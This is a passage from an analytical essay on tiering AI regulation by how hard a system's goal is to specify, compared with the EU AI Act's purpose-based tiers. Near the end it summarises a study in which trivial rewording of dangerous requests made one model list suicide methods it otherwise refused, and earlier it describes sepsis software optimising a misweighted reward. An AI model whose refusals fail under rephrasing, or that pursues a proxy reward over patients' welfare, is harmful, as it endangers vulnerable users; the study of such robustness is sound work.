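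El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest similar procedures for software with contested goals. Their example is WeBuildAI, which helps a charity decide who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity all have some voting power. Each participant can write down rules for how to share the food or let the software learn a model of their preferences from their choices. The software then combines these rules and models to recommend a recipient.

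A school could adopt a simpler version for the algebra tutor. Parents and teachers could agree on how much time the tutor should spend on practice and on explanation, who may change that balance, and which test result would trigger a review. An inspector could then check whether the school had followed the agreement without having to define what it means to understand algebra.

A voting procedure can still produce a bad decision, and people may argue about the procedure instead of the goal. If donors prefer the nearest charity and recipients prefer the neediest, the result may depend on how many votes each group gets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also distinguish goals that people cannot agree on from goals that are too complex to write down, such as producing a good translation. Voting can help settle disagreements, but a committee that agrees on what it wants from a translation still needs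 someone who can read both languages.

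## Can specification difficulty be measured, and what tiers would it give?

A law could base tiers on specification difficulty only if officials could grade it and usually agree on the grade. Researchers already take four measurements that might help: how far qualified judges agree, how well a proxy predicts a later outcome, how much a system's behaviour changes when its reward changes, and how much time and money it takes to check success. Researchers didn't design these to sort AI systems into tiers, and each can give misleading results.

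### Agreement between judges

Several qualified people judge the same cases separately, and a researcher counts how often they agree. Because people also agree by luck, researchers often report a figure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. The reliability of school exam grades also varies by subject. In 2018 Ofqual estimated that a pupil's chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in one maths qualification to 52% in one that combined English language and literature.

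Kappa also depends on how common success is. Suppose two inspectors agree on 85% of a tutor's lessons. If each passes half the lessons, kappa is 0.70. If each passes 90% of them, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa falls to 0.17 even though the inspectors disagree just as often.

A more serious problem is that judges can agree on a poor proxy. Any two clerks reading the same insurance records would agree on a patient's medical costs, yet those costs understated how ill Black patients were. Likewise, a tighter mark scheme may make examiners agree more only because it leaves out what they used to argue about.

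### Correlation with a later outcome

The second measurement compares the proxy with an outcome closer to the objective, usually one observed later. In 2008 the College Board compared scores on its SAT admissions test with first-year grades at 110 American colleges. The correlation was 0.35 among enrolled students and rose to 0.53 after the researchers corrected for the low scorers the colleges had not admitted. A regulator would have to decide which figure to use, because the test looks like a much better proxy with the correction than without it.

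Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what a single outcome can miss. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used a reward learned from clinical notes to train software that recommends treatment, then measured how strongly deaths rose as doctors' actual treatment departed from the recommendations. The slope was 0.48, compared with about 0.50 for software trained on survival or on measures of organ failure. The rewards were almost equally good by that test, but those based on outcomes led to more aggressive treatment. The slopes also can't show that following any of the recommendations would save lives, since the sickest patients often receive unusual treatment for reasons missing from their records.

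A correlation can also reverse once people act on it. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats die more often than others, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Two such drugs did suppress them, but in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. No correlation measured beforehand could have revealed this danger, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about high correlations also applies to tiers.

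### Changes in the reward

A third approach is to change the reward slightly, train the system again and see whether it behaves differently. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that researchers should treat this as a primary analysis. Health care rarely offers one prompt and uncontested signal of success. Survival matters but is known only once per patient, and a reward for short hospital stays can encourage early discharge. Designers therefore combine several signals, and the weights they choose reflect judgements about what matters. If small changes in those weights produce very different treatment, Zhao writes, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner".

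The weights in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) show how this can happen. The software gains 25 points if a patient survives intensive care and loses 25 if the patient dies, a difference of 50. It also loses a point for each one-point rise in an organ-failure score and gains a point for each one-point fall. Suppose treatment A raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, while treatment B leaves survival unchanged but lowers the organ-failure score by 1.5. Ignoring the smaller terms, A is worth 0.02 × 50 = 1 point and B is worth 1.5, so the software chooses B. The designers settled on these weights after trying several sets. If they had set the final reward at plus or minus 50, A would be worth 2 points and the software would choose A.

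Real systems have changed in similar ways. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an earlier sepsis system that was rewarded for improving the organ-failure score and recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. In the American health programme, predicting chronic illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. In simulated plasma control, a stricter reward for the X-points nearly halved their average error.

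Some of the change may have nothing to do with the reward. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied the settings of a sepsis system one kind at a time and found that its treatment recommendations could change significantly with the reward, the length of each time step, or the random seed used in training. A regulator would have to train each version several times to tell whether a change came from the reward or from an unstable learning method.

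Stable behaviour across different rewards can also be misleading. A developer could vary the weights on speed and accuracy in an algebra tutor's reward and get the same behaviour every time, because none of the rewards includes understanding. And many systems have no reward that a regulator could vary. GPT Base and GPT Tutor, for instance, used the same model with different instructions.

Zhao thinks medical systems should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible their actions are. He doesn't propose using this test to set the level of scrutiny. He also warns designers against expressing an absolute clinical prohibition as a large penalty, because software may still violate the prohibition if the reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

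### The time and cost of checking

The last measurement is how long it takes, and how much it costs, to tell whether a system succeeded. Some sepsis researchers wait 90 days to record whether a patient survived. A cooling plant's energy meter gives a reading at once, but Luo and colleagues needed three months at each site to show that the learned controller saved energy.

Testing whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers can take years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

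That figure is so large partly because deaths are rare and people want strong proof that a car won't cause them. A music app would need far less evidence, even though musical taste is harder to define than a fatal crash. The amount of checking needed therefore reflects severity as well as specification difficulty, and a regulator who used it to score both would count severity twice.

A quick check may also measure the wrong thing. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX received instant angle-of-attack readings, but those readings did not show whether the vane producing them was working. A provider can also shorten the wait for a result by choosing an earlier outcome, such as today's practice score instead of next term's exam score.

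The four measurements are better used as evidence for separate grades on stating the goal, agreeing on it and checking it, because averaging them into one number would hide these differences.

### How reliably people classify by purpose

To be worth using, specification grades would only have to compare well in reliability with the existing method of classifying systems by purpose, which people do not apply very consistently.

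Hanif tested this on a draft of the AI Act in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (2023). Seven legal experts and nine people with other backgrounds, such as data scientists, sorted systems into four risk levels, using the draft's text for some systems and a decision tree of up to 20 questions for others. Half the systems were obvious cases and half were borderline. The table gives the participants' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

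| Cases and respondents | Draft Act only | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases, legal experts | 0.512 | 0.426 |
| Obvious cases, other respondents | 0.268 | 0.450 |
| Obvious cases, everyone | 0.320 | 0.440 |
| Borderline cases, everyone | 0.231 | 0.086 |

Accuracy on the obvious cases was 65.6% without the tree (21 of 32 answers) and 71.9% with it (23 of 32). There were so few respondents that this gap is a difference of two answers.

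One borderline case was a robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. Using only the draft, most respondents called it high-risk. With the tree, they split mainly between a complete ban and the much lighter "limited risk" level. The tree's first question was whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights or the EU's values, and respondents answered it differently. Much of the disagreement was therefore about harm rather than the robot's purpose. The final Act relies more on closed lists, so these figures probably understate how much people would agree today.

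*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) used the final text and tested an online classification tool with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the main test, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 mentioned the question of whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess their product. In an earlier round, participants had struggled with the term "safety component" and with systems that did many things or were still in development. The study recorded how hard participants found the task but not how often they were wrong.

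Larger studies have counted systems whose risk tier was unclear, but the companies that made the systems did not classify them. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) found that 18% of 106 systems were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear under drafts of the Act. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, classified the systems itself, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The Institute acknowledges that missing details about the systems caused some of the uncertainty.

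The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) covered 628 German AI startups and could not assign 69 of them (11%) to a risk tier. Of the rest, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the European Commission predicted in 2021. Five language models voted on each use, based on descriptions on company websites. People with legal or technical expertise then reviewed the results and moved 49 startups from high-risk to low-risk. One of the unclassified startups sells software for monitoring batteries, which might be high-risk if it protects people from a battery fault, but the public description did not make clear whether it does. The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that classification has become easier, because the two samples and methods were so different.

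Software can recognise the high-risk tier fairly well when a description is complete. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. According to the same paper, the Act does not clearly separate its two lowest tiers.

There are no comparable figures for specification difficulty, but one study suggests where graders would struggle. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three types. They reached a kappa of 0.69, and kappas between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least where they needed expert judgement about the risks of AI. Grading specification difficulty would need that kind of judgement nearly every time.

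### Seven systems sorted both ways

The table below grades seven systems on how hard it is to state the goal, agree on it and check whether it has been met. Each of the three is graded 0 (easy), 1 (partly difficult) or 2 (hard), and a total of 4 or more puts a system under strict oversight. The grades, cut-off and severity ratings are illustrative judgements, and another grader could easily move several totals by a point or two. The AI Act classes follow the European Commission's draft guidelines, except for the transparency duties, which come from Article 50.

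| System | AI Act class | State | Agree | Check | Total | Severity | Oversight by difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling optimiser | Not high-risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Low | Light |
| Grid safety controller | High-risk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | High | Light |
| Exam scorer | High-risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Medium | Light |
| Practice tutor | Not high-risk | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Medium | Strict |
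| Companion chatbot | Transparency duties | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | High for some users | Strict |
| Duplicate detector in admissions | Exempt through the filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low | Light |
| Poem generator | Transparency duties | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Low | Strict |

The two methods agree only on the cooling optimiser and the duplicate detector. The optimiser saves electricity while a separate system protects the equipment, and the European Commission tells providers to take such backups into account. The duplicate detector marks identical application files for staff to review. It would score higher if it looked for duplicate applicants, because twins share a surname, an address and a date of birth.

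A critical operator uses the grid safety controller to shut down parts of an electricity network and prevent damage. Engineers can specify most of what it should do and see the voltage immediately, but they may wait years for the kind of storm that would properly test it. The Act regulates it strictly because a failure could cut off power to hospitals, and this is clearly better than the tier it would get from specification difficulty.

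The exam scorer falls one point below the cut-off because it has a mark scheme and exams can be re-marked, so the methods give different results. In a subject like English, where a pupil's chance of getting the right grade can be close to 50%, a grader might reasonably score agreement as 2, which would match the Act's result.

Conversely, the Commission's draft leaves out the practice tutor, which scores 5 because understanding is hard to define and slow to check. The Turkish pupils' unnoticed losses with GPT Base suggest that this score reflects a real danger the Act's list does not cover.

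People talk to companion chatbots for friendship or comfort. Under the Act, the provider has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but has few other duties unless the chatbot does something the Act lists or bans, such as recognising emotions from a user's voice. A user may want to feel less lonely this evening, while their family may care more about whether the user still sees friends in a year. The score of 6 matches a serious risk, since some users confide in a chatbot when they are in distress. But a regulator who looked only at severity would have noticed that risk too.

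The poem generator scores 4 because nobody can define a good poem and readers disagree about which poems are good. The Act requires only that its provider mark the text as artificial. According to European Parliament Research, this duty began on 2 December for some generators that were on sale before August 2026.

The next table shows the results of the other versions of the proposal. Under "Either test", a system gets strict oversight if it is high-risk under the Act or scores at least 4. Under "Both tests", it must meet both conditions. The last column shows the cautious version, in which specification difficulty affects only the kind of oversight.

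| System | Either test | Both tests | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling optimiser | Light | Light | A little: temperature alarms and energy records |
| Grid safety controller | Strict | Light | A lot: fixed limits, drills with false readings and storms |
| Exam scorer | Strict | Light | A lot: examiners re-mark a sample, pupils can appeal |
| Practice tutor | Strict | Light | Some: regular tests without the tutor |
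| Companion chatbot | Strict | Light | A lot: trials of conversations about distress, follow-up of users |
| Duplicate detector | Light | Light | A little: staff confirm each match |
| Poem generator | Strict | Light | A little: a label on the text |

Replacing purpose with specification difficulty would put the poem generator under strict oversight and remove the grid controller from it, which is hard to defend. Requiring both tests would leave the strict tier empty. Lowering the cut-off to 3 would return the exam scorer to the tier, but the grid controller would return only at a cut-off of 2. Accepting either test keeps every system that the Act already covers and adds the tutor and the chatbot. The drawback is that it also adds the poem generator.

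The cautious version handles all seven sensibly, but partly because it uses a direct judgement of severity that the Act's lists do not always provide. Only the tutor clearly needs the difficulty grade to be noticed, since its harm is moderate and slow and would otherwise be easy to overlook.

### Gaming the grade

A provider could make its goal look precise by choosing a narrow proxy. The tutor's maker might declare that its only objective is to raise the share of practice questions answered correctly. People can state that goal, agree on what it means and check it instantly, so the total would fall from 5 to 0. The provider could also manipulate the measurements by choosing like-minded judges, an early follow-up date or a narrow range of reward weights.

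A regulator could respond by grading what the provider promises its customers. If the provider advertises that children will understand algebra, understanding is the objective, whatever the software optimises. An independent assessor could then choose the outcome and test whether the proxy predicts it. The test need not take long, since the Turkish trial showed within a single session that practice scores were a poor proxy.

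This reply is good, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the trial, and using advertising to identify the real objective makes the grade depend on purpose again. Providers can also tone down their promises. A provider that sells "extra algebra practice" and never mentions understanding might still get the lower grade, though schools might then be less keen to buy.

### Knowing the tier before sale

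Case-by-case scoring would make it harder for a provider to know its duties in advance, and mistakes are expensive. A 2021 study for the European Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. If the exam scorer were outside the Act's list, one point on the illustrative scale could decide whether its maker had to pay that.

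The existing method offers less certainty than its defenders suggest. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that lawmakers defined the tiers by assessing risk in the abstract, but providers still have to assess risk when they classify their own systems. Providers may be unable to get some of the facts they need. For example, software that protects infrastructure is high-risk only if its operator is officially critical, and the European Commission confirms that operators need not reveal this to their suppliers. The Commission's draft also counts software as a safety component if it detects maintenance needs that could endanger people when ignored, but it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because other safety systems keep working.

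These faults don't make a scoring system more certain. A better reply is that lawmakers could do the scoring themselves, once for each kind of product, and publish the results as a list. A company could then look up "adaptive tutors" as easily as it now looks up "exam scoring". The list would be less accurate than scoring each product separately, since a tutor for multiplication tables is easier to check than one for algebra. Lawmakers would also have to update the list as products changed.

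The objection is weaker against the cautious version. If graders disagree under that version, a provider may have to run a different test, but it stays in the same tier.

### Models with many uses

General-purpose models are a problem for both methods. The appliedAI Institute found 2,451 uses among its 628 startups, about four each, and warns that the Act's assumption of one intended purpose per use "might not always hold". The same document-analysis software may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing.

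The institute dealt with this by classifying each startup by its riskiest use. Doing the same with specification difficulty would put almost any general chatbot under strict oversight, because someone will ask it for a poem or comfort. Its maker would gain nothing by making it safer at other tasks.

A regulator could grade each use separately and assign the duties to the company that offers it. A firm that turns a general model into an algebra tutor would be responsible for how it checks learning, while the model's developer would have to supply information about known faults. The Act already divides some duties this way. The division works less well when a pupil at home asks a general chatbot for help with algebra, since no firm has offered the chatbot as a tutor.

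### Harmless creative uses

The poem generator's seemingly absurd score depends on who has to agree. Specification difficulty covers agreement among those concerned, and for a birthday poem that group may include only the person who asked for it. They can read the poem and decide at once whether they like it. If only their view counts, the grade for agreement falls from 2 to 0 and the total from 4 to 2, well below the cut-off. A school that used the same generator to choose texts for every pupil would have to consider teachers and parents as well.

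A simpler solution is to set a minimum level of severity. If a score of 4 or more led to strict oversight only where a failure could do at least moderate harm, the tutor and the chatbot would still get strict oversight, but the poem generator would not. Combined with the Act's own list, this rule would put four of the seven systems under strict oversight, which is probably the most defensible result of any combination here. The rule resembles the threshold that Barrett and colleagues suggested for powerful agents. However, the severity rating would need its own definition, and providers would have an obvious reason to argue that their systems should be rated low.

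### The case for tiers by application domain

*Beyond Benchmarks* raises a more basic objection, that no score taken before sale can be trusted to predict how an AI system will behave. It compares AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a similar theory of language models, so good results on one set of questions do not guarantee good results on the next.

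The researchers tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests, such as requests for help with smuggling or suicide. They wrote each request in 20 versions that differed only in details such as punctuation, capital letters or the wording of the introduction, which produced 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. One model refused to describe methods of suicide when given one version of a request but listed some when given another.

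They would sort systems by field instead. Systems in fields such as medical diagnosis, driving and legal decisions would need human oversight and audits of their behaviour in real use. Less risky applications, such as summarising text, generating images and recommending content, would need clear warnings.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on a single test score. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the AI models were small by today's standards and another AI model judged the answers. Crash tests are also less reassuring than the comparison implies. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US introduced a test in which just the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 car models tested earned a good or acceptable rating, although cars of that kind had done well in older tests.

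The argument weakens some specification grades more than others. A correlation measured in a trial may not hold for new users, just as a safety score may not. But the judgement that understanding algebra is hard to define does not depend on how any model performs, so it would still hold even if every test result were worthless.

Sorting by field could also put the companion chatbot in too low a tier. The chatbot makes no diagnosis and decides no legal case, so a regulator who followed the paper's examples might well ask only for a warning label. But the paper's evidence includes a model that listed methods of suicide after a trivial change in wording, and people in distress are more likely to ask a companion for such information than to ask a program that summarises documents.
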